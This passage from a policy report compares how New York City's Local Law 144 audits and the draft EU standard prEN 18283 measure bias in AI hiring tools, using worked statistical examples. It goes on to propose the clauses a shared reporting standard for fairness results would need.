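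Older Supreme Court decisions are more permissive. *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987) allow voluntary affirmative action if there is a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated job category and the measure is temporary, narrowly tailored and not unnecessarily harmful to other employees (ASE, *What's New at the EEOC*). The EEOC withdrew its guidelines on such plans in June 2026, but that does not reverse the two decisions (J. J. Keller, *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans*, 2026). The Justice Department's opinion suggests that later rulings have weakened them. It also holds that white and male applicants can bring disparate-impact claims on the same terms as anyone else, so an employer that overcorrects could face a claim from those applicants.

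The Dutch institute faulted Meta for failing to adjust its algorithm when the results differed by sex. A US employer that adjusted its own system for that reason could, in the Justice Department's view, be breaking discrimination law. The Dutch finding does not make every kind of adjustment lawful, and fixed shares for men and women would raise harder questions than removing an input that serves mainly as a proxy for sex. Still, a company that uses one system in both countries can't assume that a correction one authority expects will be lawful in the other country. It should record what it changed, whether the new rule treats people differently by group, and why it made the change, because a US court may treat the reason as evidence of intent.

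## What existing standards and audit laws require

Courts usually examine a system after someone complains about it, but audit laws and technical standards apply earlier, so they have to specify in advance what the tester must do. New York City's hiring law and the draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, do this in nearly opposite ways. The city's law sets the formula and requires employers to publish the result. The European draft lets the provider (the company that develops the system) choose the formula, but the provider must justify and record the choice.

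| Choice | New York City's Local Law 144 | Draft prEN 18283, under the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Records of the tool's past use, which employers may pool, or test data if there are too few records | The system's data and outputs; testing real-world outcomes is only recommended |
| Groups | Sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these | Groups at risk, starting from a list in the EU Charter |
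| Metric | Impact ratio | The provider chooses one for each risk |
| Pass mark | None | The provider sets it before testing |
| Margin of error | None | The provider has to show that the system is acceptable |
| Independence | The auditor may have no stake in the tool | Most providers of listed high-risk uses assess themselves |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website | None; the record goes in the technical file |
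| Re-testing | Every year | The Act requires monitoring after sale |

### How New York City's audit works

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The detailed rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, a page from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

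The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore doesn't apply to an employer that gives the tool's score and a manager's rating equal weight, but it would if the employer raised the score's weight to 51%.

The auditor calculates impact ratios from selection rates, or from scoring rates if the tool gives scores. A scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median, however far above, so it can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 people in each of two groups score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them come from the first group, the selection rates are 16% and 4%, a ratio of 0.25.

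Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating it. A rejected applicant could still cite the figure in a discrimination claim, because the law doesn't limit anyone's right to sue.

The racial categories come from the federal form for yearly workforce reports. The EEOC voted in December 2026 to end those reports, so the city may have to write the categories into its own rules. The city's list does not include age or disability.

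### Small groups in the official example

The city's rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants of known sex and race. Only one of the 14 combinations of sex and ethnic group, Native American women, has an impact ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, compared with 215 of 412 white men, for a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The formula used earlier gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 1.40, but the rules don't require auditors to report one.

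The auditor may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Native American women are 0.7% of the applicants in the example, and without them the lowest ratio is 0.806, for Black men. Two auditors could therefore follow the rules with the same data and report lowest ratios on opposite sides of 0.8. An auditor who leaves out a category must justify the omission and publish the category's size and its selection or scoring rate, as CIO Dive reports, so readers can calculate the missing ratio. The auditor must also report how many people had no recorded sex or race (250 in the example), but need not report how many of them the tool selected.

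Publishing the counts also lets readers find mistakes that they couldn't find from the ratios by race alone. The city's example contains one. Its table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, giving a selection rate of 50% and an impact ratio of 0.97. Its table by race and sex lists 395, with selection rates of 43.9% for men and 43.2% for women, which cannot average 50%. The counts for every other ethnic group match between the two tables. Recalculating from the second table gives Hispanic applicants an impact ratio of about 0.84.

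### Pooling data from several employers

A single employer may have too few applicants for a useful audit, so New York City lets employers that use the same tool pool their records. National Law Review's *NYC DCWP Adopts Rules to Implement Law Governing Automated Employment Decision Tools* explains that an employer may rely on a pooled audit only if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool.

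Contributing records doesn't mean that they affect the result much. In this example, a small employer has a serious disparity that a large one hides:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Pooled | 550 of 1,100 | 520 of 1,100 | 0.95 |

The small employer can publish the 0.95. Pooling employers' data can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist at any single employer. Suppose one employer selects 60% of its applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and another selects 20% from each. If group A makes up 800 of the first employer's 1,000 applicants and 200 of the second's 1,000, the pooled selection rates are 52% for group A and 28% for group B. The pooled impact ratio is 0.54, although each employer's ratio is 1.

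An employer that has never used the tool relies entirely on data from other employers' applicants. The city in effect assumes that the result will hold for the employer's own applicants, and the employer doesn't have to check until the next yearly audit.

Combining results from different jobs can hide a disparity in the same way, and the rules don't require separate figures for each job. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

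### Evidence on compliance

Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may still have complied with the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to announce that decision. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain this too, since an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

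In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city agency's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records and inadequate reviews of bias audits among the failings. The agency promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

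The penalties could be substantial if the agency imposed them. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500. Weak detection therefore looks like a bigger problem than the size of the fines.

*Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive enforcement by the agency, which has more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. The prediction concerns the agency's work in general, so it is not evidence that more employers now publish audits.

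### From the AI Act to a harmonised standard

The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk systems, including tools that sort CVs or score creditworthiness. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for possible biases and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. It doesn't name a metric. A harmonised standard is meant to supply the technical detail, and it becomes official in five steps:

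1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies, to write the standard.
2. Experts on their joint committee, JTC 21, draft it.
3. National standards bodies collect comments on the draft and vote on it. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation, explains that people and organisations in member countries can comment without belonging to a standards body.
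4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its original request.
5. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

The Commission's May 2023 request set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed it and a second deadline in August 2025, according to the European Parliament timeline. They had already warned that the work would probably last into 2026 (Kroet (2025), in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). In October 2025 they agreed to let small groups of experts finish some drafts and to skip the final vote on any draft that had passed the vote in step 3, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025).

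The EU amended the Act in 2026 partly because these standards were missing. The amendment delayed the rules for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

As of October 2026, the Commission had cited only one of the AI standards. EN 18286, cited on 14 October, covers quality management. *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), from the Estonian standards body EVS, describes requirements for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the standard was written to provide a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have such a system. A provider that follows EN 18286 should have orderly testing procedures, but gains no presumption that its bias tests are adequate under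 Article 10.

The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems that might have saved time, but rejected it because its concept of risk and overall objective differ fundamentally from those of the Act.

Developers of language models cannot yet gain a presumption of compliance by following a standard. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not bring that presumption either.

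### What the draft standard on bias requires

The experts began work on prEN 18283 in November 2024, and the draft opened for public comment in October 2026. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's summary, says the draft covers bias in data and bias caused by the design of an algorithm. The scope also includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording gives the provider and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, some influence over what counts as bias, although the Act and discrimination law still limit what they can accept.

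According to Napolitano, the draft requires the provider to start from the characteristics in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and identify which groups are at risk. The provider must then choose and justify a metric for each risk and set its error tolerances before testing. It must record all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

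The Charter's list is much longer than New York's and includes disability, age, religion, sexual orientation, language, social origin and property. Providers rarely have records of all these characteristics, and they would need to meet the strict conditions in Article 4a before collecting data on some of them, such as religion and sexual orientation.

Setting tolerances in advance makes it harder to choose a pass mark that fits the result, but two careful providers could still reach opposite verdicts. A provider that chose equal opportunity would pass the hiring tool in city one, while one that required an impact ratio of at least 0.8 would fail it. Each could reasonably justify its choice, and the draft acknowledges that a system cannot optimise all the metrics at once.

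The draft treats uncertainty more strictly than New York does. Its tests require evidence that a system is acceptable, rather than presuming it is until someone proves otherwise. The tool described earlier with an impact ratio of 0.85 would fail such a test at a pass mark of 0.8, because its sample was too small. This approach would help small groups, provided companies cannot avoid it by merging those groups into larger ones.

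Testing is compulsory for the data and the system's output, but only recommended for real-world outcomes. A CV-screening tool could therefore pass the compulsory tests even if recruiters follow its recommendations for one group and ignore them for another.

### Secrecy and self-assessment

Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, doubted that standards bodies could settle such questions. A detailed standard might not suit the variety of AI systems, while a vague one would give providers little guidance. Standards bodies also lack a clear mandate to decide what fairness means, and the interested parties may never agree. prEN 18283 avoids much of this difficulty by regulating only how a provider chooses, but this leaves the decision to the company being tested.

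Napolitano objects that the bias profile stays between the provider and the authorities, so a rejected applicant cannot learn which metric or tolerance the provider chose. Most providers of systems for employment, credit, education and welfare also assess their own compliance, without an outside audit before anyone uses the system. New York's audits have serious faults, but readers can find the ones that employers publish and recalculate their figures.

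The drafting process has also been fairly closed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, asked who employed the experts on JTC 21 and complained that large technology companies dominated the committee. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the group that it was not responsible for the standards bodies' output or procedures and could only review the results. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions.

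In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission accepted a larger role. It said that it must monitor the work in detail, that seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee, and that it had reviewed every draft in February 2025. It defended keeping the working papers confidential by arguing that draft standards have no legal effect until the Commission cites them, and that releasing the papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry.

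The legal argument is reasonable, but the experts have already made many of the important choices by the time of the enquiry. An outsider who sees only the draft cannot tell which metrics or limits the experts rejected, or why.

On the claim that industry dominates the committee, the Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. It also said it held no official statistics and that the membership list doesn't name members' employers. Outsiders therefore can't check either side's claim.

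The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness, and published that request two days later (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

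The draft standard prEN 18283 may not meet the Commission's checklist, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. A provider's written justification makes its choice of metric less arbitrary, and another tester could repeat the chosen test. But a second provider with the same system could choose a different test, so the Commission will have to decide whether reproducing a provider's result is enough.

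### Other bias standards and rules for auditors

None of the other main documents on bias sets a general pass mark for fairness. Most describe a procedure or a menu of methods:

| Document | What it provides |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | A description of ways to measure bias, with no requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Methods for treating bias in classification and regression |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | A procedure for considering bias throughout a system's life |
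| Singapore's AI Verify | Software tests and process checks, with no pass mark |
| India's TEC 57050:2023 | A procedure that includes setting thresholds for the system under test |

The two ISO/IEC documents are widely available but have little legal force. Singapore adopted the first in 2026 as Singapore Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026). Europe published the second in November 2024 as a technical specification, CEN-CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024). Following the specification does not give providers a presumption of complying with the AI Act. It covers models that predict a category (classification) or a number (regression) and is not designed for models that write free text. Davis and Schmidt observe that both the specification and a related European report on data quality avoid the contested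 question of what bias is.

IEEE 7003-2024, a standard from an international engineering association, also uses the term "bias profile" for a running record of who might be affected, what data the developer used and how the developer assessed bias. Under the standard, developers should also watch for changes in the data after release, since earlier results may no longer hold after a distribution shift.

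AI Verify combines software tests of fairness, explainability and robustness with questions about how a company manages its system. Its makers state that it does not define ethical standards. India's voluntary standard, from the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, has three steps: assessing the risk of bias, setting thresholds for the metrics, and testing the system. Two systems with the same rating under this standard may have met different thresholds, so a published rating needs to include them.

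Two projects are at an earlier stage. In July 2025, NIST published an outline for a standard on testing and evaluating AI, and it plans to hand its early drafts to standards bodies to develop. ISO/IEC's *Identification and treatment of bias in AI by healthcare organizations* (2025) is a proposed specification for organisations that buy AI systems for health care. It would cover procurement, implementation and monitoring, the stages at which a hospital can check whether a developer's result holds for its own patients.

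On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on third-party AI auditors, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the governor's office calls these the first such standards in the country.

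Its description of the laws mentions no fairness metric or pass mark. Rules of this kind can exclude an auditor who has a stake in the tool, but they do not change the formula. An honest, registered auditor who applied New York's method to the two employers in the pooling example would still report an impact ratio of 0.95.

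## What a shared standard would need to specify

Neither New York's rules nor the draft European standard gives someone in another city everything they would need to judge a result. A shared standard could do so without setting one score for everyone. It would list the information every published measurement must include and specify who makes the choices that depend on the place.

### The clauses

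| Clause | What to state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and population | The decision, what staff do with the output, and whom it affects | A result for one use or population may not hold for another |
| Data, date and label | Where and when the records arose, who is missing from them, and the exact rule for the outcome | A different cut-off or proxy can change the result |
| Groups | The wording of each category, who assigned people to it, and how many have no label | Wrong labels can shrink or widen a gap |
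| Metric | The formula, the range it can reach, and the inputs that make it fail | Metrics with the same name can use different formulas |
| Pass mark | The value, who set it, when and why | Someone who sets it after the test can fit it to the result |
| Margin of error | The interval, the smallest detectable gap, and who gets the benefit of the doubt | Chance alone can produce large gaps in small groups |
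| Shifts and threats | The changes and attacks tested, and what the attacker could see | The score covers only what the tester tried |
| Unit of privacy | ε, δ, the unit of data and the period | The same ε can protect a single trip or a whole person |
| Legal test | The law, its date, and which step of a claim the evidence supports | The same ratio can have different legal consequences |
| Software version | The version, settings and score threshold | A new threshold alone can change every rate |
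| Expiry | A date, and the events that require a new test sooner | Sites and systems change |

Writing the metric clause involves checking how the metric behaves as well as stating its formula. Rampisela and colleagues suggest five questions for anyone designing a metric: which inputs make it fail, what range it has, which inputs produce the extremes, how sensitive it is, and whether it duplicates an existing metric. The impact ratio, for example, fails if the tool selects nobody. It runs from 0, when the tool selects nobody from one group, to 1, when the groups' selection rates are equal. It is very sensitive when selection rates are low. If both groups start at 5% and one falls to 4%, the ratio drops from 1 to 0.8, but a fall from 50% to 49% reduces it only to 0.98.

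For the expiry clause, the Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) recommends a defined method for checking that a replacement model matches the old one before it goes live. Other events that should trigger a new test include a new score threshold, a new data source, a changed definition of the outcome, a change in the law and a jump in selection rates. If the tool in city one had selected 24% of group B in the test and then 30% of the next 1,000 applicants from that group, chance would be unlikely to explain the increase. The employer can check selection rates without waiting to learn which applicants could do the job.

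Claims that data are anonymous also need an expiry date. The Royal Statistical Society points out that the risk of identifying someone depends on the models and other datasets available, which keep improving. A correct differential privacy guarantee doesn't weaken this way, because the proof holds whatever tools an attacker has.

### What can be common and what has to be local

| The same everywhere | Declared locally |
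|---|---|
| Definitions and formulas | The groups to compare |
| The procedure, including recording choices before the test | The metric that suits the decision |
| The reporting format | The pass mark |
| A duty to publish raw counts | The justification for each choice |

The raw counts matter most, because anyone who prefers a different metric from the provider's, such as a regulator, can calculate it without asking for more data. The eight counts from city one are enough to check demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity.

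The counts apply only to one threshold and one set of groups. Employers also rarely find out whether the people they rejected could have done the job, and when they don't, only selection rates are available. The counts also describe only city one, no matter how many metrics a reader calculates from them.

A shared standard would also need to specify who has the authority to make the local choices. In the audit procedure of Jafta and colleagues, the regulator makes them and the auditor only does the calculations. A pass mark borrowed from another population would count as evidence under distribution shift, and whoever borrowed it would have to justify it. This division is better than leaving every choice to the provider, but it requires a regulator with enough statistical skill.

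Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) explain how people without that skill can take part. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* separates four things that AI researchers often run together: the broad concept, a precise definition of it, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting measurements. The main example is text that demeans social groups. The definition might list patterns such as comparing people to animals, and the instrument might be a set of instructions for human annotators. People with disabilities could point out, without knowing anything about the software, that the list omits text calling them "inspirational".

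Separating the definition from the measure would also help with hiring. "Equally qualified people should have an equal chance of an interview" is a definition that applicants can debate, while the gap in true positive rates between groups is one way to measure it. If two cities disagree, a record that lists both separately would show whether they disagree about what fairness means or only about how to calculate it.

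### What existing proposals add

Several of the clauses already exist in other documents. Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short documents that accompany a model, state its intended uses, and break down its results by group and conditions of use.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out 29 recommendations for health data, known as STANDING Together. They cover where data came from and how people were assigned to groups in much more detail than a typical model card does. Under these recommendations, the documentation should explain whether patients reported their own characteristics, how many are recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and which groups are missing. It should also explain any merging of categories.

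Two features of STANDING Together would be useful in a general standard. First, anyone who can't meet a recommendation should document and explain this, and flag it as a source of uncertainty that could contribute to harm. Missing information then counts against the result. Second, it gives separate advice to the people who build a dataset and the people who use it. The builders may be the only ones who know about some of the faults in the data, but they don't know what each user wants it for. Providers and employers could divide the work on a hiring tool in the same way.

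*FUTURE-AI* (2025), a guideline for AI in health care by 117 experts from 50 countries, recommends 30 practices. *ESR Essentials*, advice for radiologists, highlights the guideline's attention to differences between institutions, such as their patients, equipment and computer systems. A hospital needs to know about these differences before relying on another hospital's result. Other practices apply after testing and, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, include periodic audits for declining performance and a log of the AI's predictions and the clinicians' decisions. An evaluator can use such a log to see whether staff follow the system's advice more often for one group than for another.

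The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) calls for a common framework that includes measures of uncertainty, results for subgroups and tests of robustness. For high-stakes uses, it also calls for evidence of the system's performance under distribution shift and an explicit check of whether the system is working on data similar to its training data. Its example of poor practice is live facial recognition, where accuracy claims sometimes come without confidence intervals, information on sampling or results for different groups.

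### Whether reporting rules work

There is more evidence about whether developers fill in such documents than about whether the documents improve decisions. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. The sections they most often left out included those on limitations and evaluation, which a buyer in another city would need.

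The researchers then added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found that the new cards were moderately associated with more weekly downloads. This suggests that people notice documentation, but it doesn't show that they chose more suitable models.

The search that found only 18 audit reports among 391 New York employers suggests that legal duties don't guarantee compliance either. STANDING Together has broad support, but its development tested whether people agreed with its recommendations, not what results they produce. In the online votes, organisers would have removed any recommendation that at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude, but none reached that level. A final meeting of 26 people removed three recommendations and added one.

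The closest thing to evidence of changed decisions comes from the 16 differential privacy practitioners mentioned earlier, who based new settings on similar past projects. That evidence is weak, so a standard should come with a trial. Regulators could give some buyers the full record and others only the headline score, then compare how often each group picks a tool that later fails a local test.

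### What makes a result auditable

An auditor needs to be able to run the system as well as read its records. The Royal Statistical Society argues that observed outputs can't show how a system would behave under other conditions. For example, an auditor can't tell from records of past applications whether a CV tool responds to names. The Society also argues that firms often have little incentive to produce evidence of harm, and it wants regulators to have the power to make them do so.

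To check a measurement, outsiders need the counts and the calculation. The mistake in New York's official example was discovered only because the city had published counts in two tables. For complicated methods, outsiders also need the code. Jafta and colleagues published theirs, along with the random seeds and dataset-level results, so anyone can reproduce part of their simulation exactly and the rest approximately.

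The auditor also needs a log of every test, passed or failed, with its date, data and software version. A pass means much less if it followed eleven failures. A developer who keeps the log can leave entries out, so it would be safer for an independent body to hold the test records, run each submitted version and log the result automatically.

Payment is harder to fix, because an auditor with no financial stake in a tool may still want the employer's business next year. A regulator could assign auditors from a public register, at a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and have a second auditor repeat a random sample of audits. California's new register is a possible starting point, though registration alone wouldn't stop companies from picking a lenient auditor.

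Under European privacy rules, a provider probably can't share sensitive group data with an outside auditor. The auditor could instead send its code to the provider and receive only the counts, but it would then have to trust that the provider had run the code on the right records.

### A completed record for two cities

Suppose city one is New York and city two is in an EU member state. The hiring tool screens applicants for a technical job, with men as group A and women as group B. During the trial, every applicant takes a practical test regardless of the tool's result, so the employer learns who is qualified. The provider is following the European rules and the draft standard on bias, although neither applies yet.

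| Entry | City one, New York | City two, EU | Can city two reuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Choosing whom to interview | The same | Yes |
| Population | 1,000 men and 1,000 women who applied there | 1,000 men and 1,000 women who applied there | No |
| Data and date | Its applications, January to June 2026 | Its applications, January to June 2026 | No |
| Label | A pass in the practical test | The same | Definition only |
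| Groups | Sex, as applicants reported it; the law also requires race or ethnicity, and combinations | Sex, as applicants reported it; the provider also considers the EU Charter's list | Wording for sex only |
| Men selected | 400 of 500 qualified, 50 of 500 unqualified | 400 of 500 qualified, 50 of 500 unqualified | No |
| Women selected | 160 of 200 qualified, 80 of 800 unqualified | 320 of 400 qualified, 60 of 600 unqualified | No |
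| Metric | Impact ratio, required by the city | Gap in true positive rates, chosen by the provider | Formula only |
| Pass mark | None in the law | Data must show a gap below 10 points; set by the provider before the test | No |
| Result, with 95% interval | 0.53 (0.47 to 0.61) | 0 points (5.3 points either way) | No |
| Changes tested | Ten CV layouts, using its own CVs | The same layouts, using its own CVs | List only |
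| Privacy | ε = 2, δ = 10⁻⁸, for each person in the training data | The same | Yes, for this version |
| Legal test | Yearly audit under Local Law 144 | National law on indirect discrimination; later the AI Act | No |
| Version | 3.2, score threshold 60 | The same | Yes |
| Expiry | One year, or after a listed event | A date the provider sets, or after a listed event | List of events only |

The privacy guarantee is the only numerical result that city two can reuse. It depends on how the provider trained the model, so it still holds when the finished model moves to another city. But it protects the people in the training data, not the applicants in either city. If the provider retrained the tool on city two's applicants, the tool would need a new guarantee.

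The two headline results look contradictory because they use different metrics. Readers can use the counts to calculate both metrics for both cities.

Adding the margin of error also changes an earlier verdict. City two's ratio of 0.84 passed the 0.8 threshold, but its 95% interval runs from 0.76 to 0.94, so the tool would not pass if the provider had to show that the ratio was at least 0.8. With the same selection rates, the provider would need about 3,750 applicants of each sex to show that.

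### Who should make the local choices

The people a system makes decisions about may want to test things that experts leave out. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people with no AI training how they would judge the fairness of a credit rating system. They first described fairness in their own words. The researchers then explained eight existing metrics and helped the participants turn their ideas into criteria that software could check.

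They produced 47 criteria:

| Type of criterion | Number |
|---|---|
| Rules about which facts the model uses, or how much weight it gives them | 18 |
| One existing metric | 15 |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 |
| A new metric for outcomes | 6 |

Only 2 of the 15 criteria that used a single existing metric concerned age or gender. The other 13 concerned characteristics that discrimination law usually doesn't protect. For example, one participant wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of a good rating as other workers with good credit. Another participant wanted to protect people over 65 as well as those under 25, whereas credit research usually protects only the younger group. Most participants set the maximum unfairness they would accept between 0% and 20%, but two rejected a fixed limit because they thought it should depend on the situation.

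Ten of the criteria required the developer to leave certain facts, such as gender or whether the applicant had a telephone, out of the training data. This is easy to check but may achieve little, because other facts can reveal a person's gender. Ferrara describes a better test, in which the auditor calculates how much each fact contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict the person's group from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the system treats the groups differently, even if their selection rates are equal.

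Eighteen participants are too few to set a country's pass marks. Their average age was 31, they considered only credit, and the metrics they had just learned about may have shaped what they asked for. The results are more useful as a list of concerns a regulator might have missed. A sensible division of responsibility would have the law set the minimum list of groups, affected people propose additions and say which errors matter most to them, and the regulator choose the metric and pass mark and publish its reasons.

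### Objections to a shared standard

Some researchers think fairness depends too much on context to standardise. Selbst and colleagues (2019) argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that a tool designed for one social setting can mislead or do harm in another. They also criticised evaluations that ignore the people who act on the software's output. The first point is a strong argument against a universal score but a weaker one against common reporting, since readers can't tell how two settings differ if nobody has described them. The second justifies adding a record of what recruiters or doctors did with the system's recommendations to most existing reporting forms. Wallach and colleagues also call for evaluators to re-examine an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context.

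A procedure without a number could also let companies choose easy tests. *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health* (Bærøe, Miyata-Sturm and Henden, 2020) similarly argues that the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines left too much to local discretion. A provider could report a metric its tool passes and omit one it fails. Published counts would expose the failure only if someone calculated the other metric. For each type of decision, the regulator should therefore name at least one metric that every provider has to report, and providers could add others.

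Enforcement may not need a common pass mark, because a test can have a common error rate, such as flagging 5% of fair systems, without one. The Royal Statistical Society says that statistical tests can provide "objective thresholds", and that measures of security, accuracy, fairness and explainability can be combined into a single score. Jafta and colleagues cite the society's paper with approval but conclude that regulators should not adopt a fixed threshold for disparities between places. The two positions are closer than they look, since regulators could share an error rate while setting different thresholds.

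Regulators can also set common thresholds for when to investigate, as US agencies did with the four-fifths rule, and for how precise a test must be. A single combined score is harder to defend because it hides differences that a buyer would want to know about. A system that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for fairness has the same average as one that scores 0.7 for both.

The last objection is cost, which is a real problem for small firms. But the provider needs to complete much of the record only once: the software version, the formulas, the privacy guarantee and the list of changes tested. Some consultation is also cheap. The vouchers for the 18 participants in the credit study cost about $360 in total, although the researchers' time would have cost far more. Wallach and colleagues say that people without the time or budget to consult social scientists can still use the four-part framework,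 but that consultation is wise when the stakes are high.

Small samples are a harder problem than paperwork. An employer with 50 applicants from each group and selection rates near 45% can measure the difference between the groups' rates only to within about 20 percentage points. It could pool its records with other employers', as New York allows, provided the record shows each employer's counts separately. Even then, the small employer may have to report that it had too few applicants to tell whether its own use of the tool is fair.
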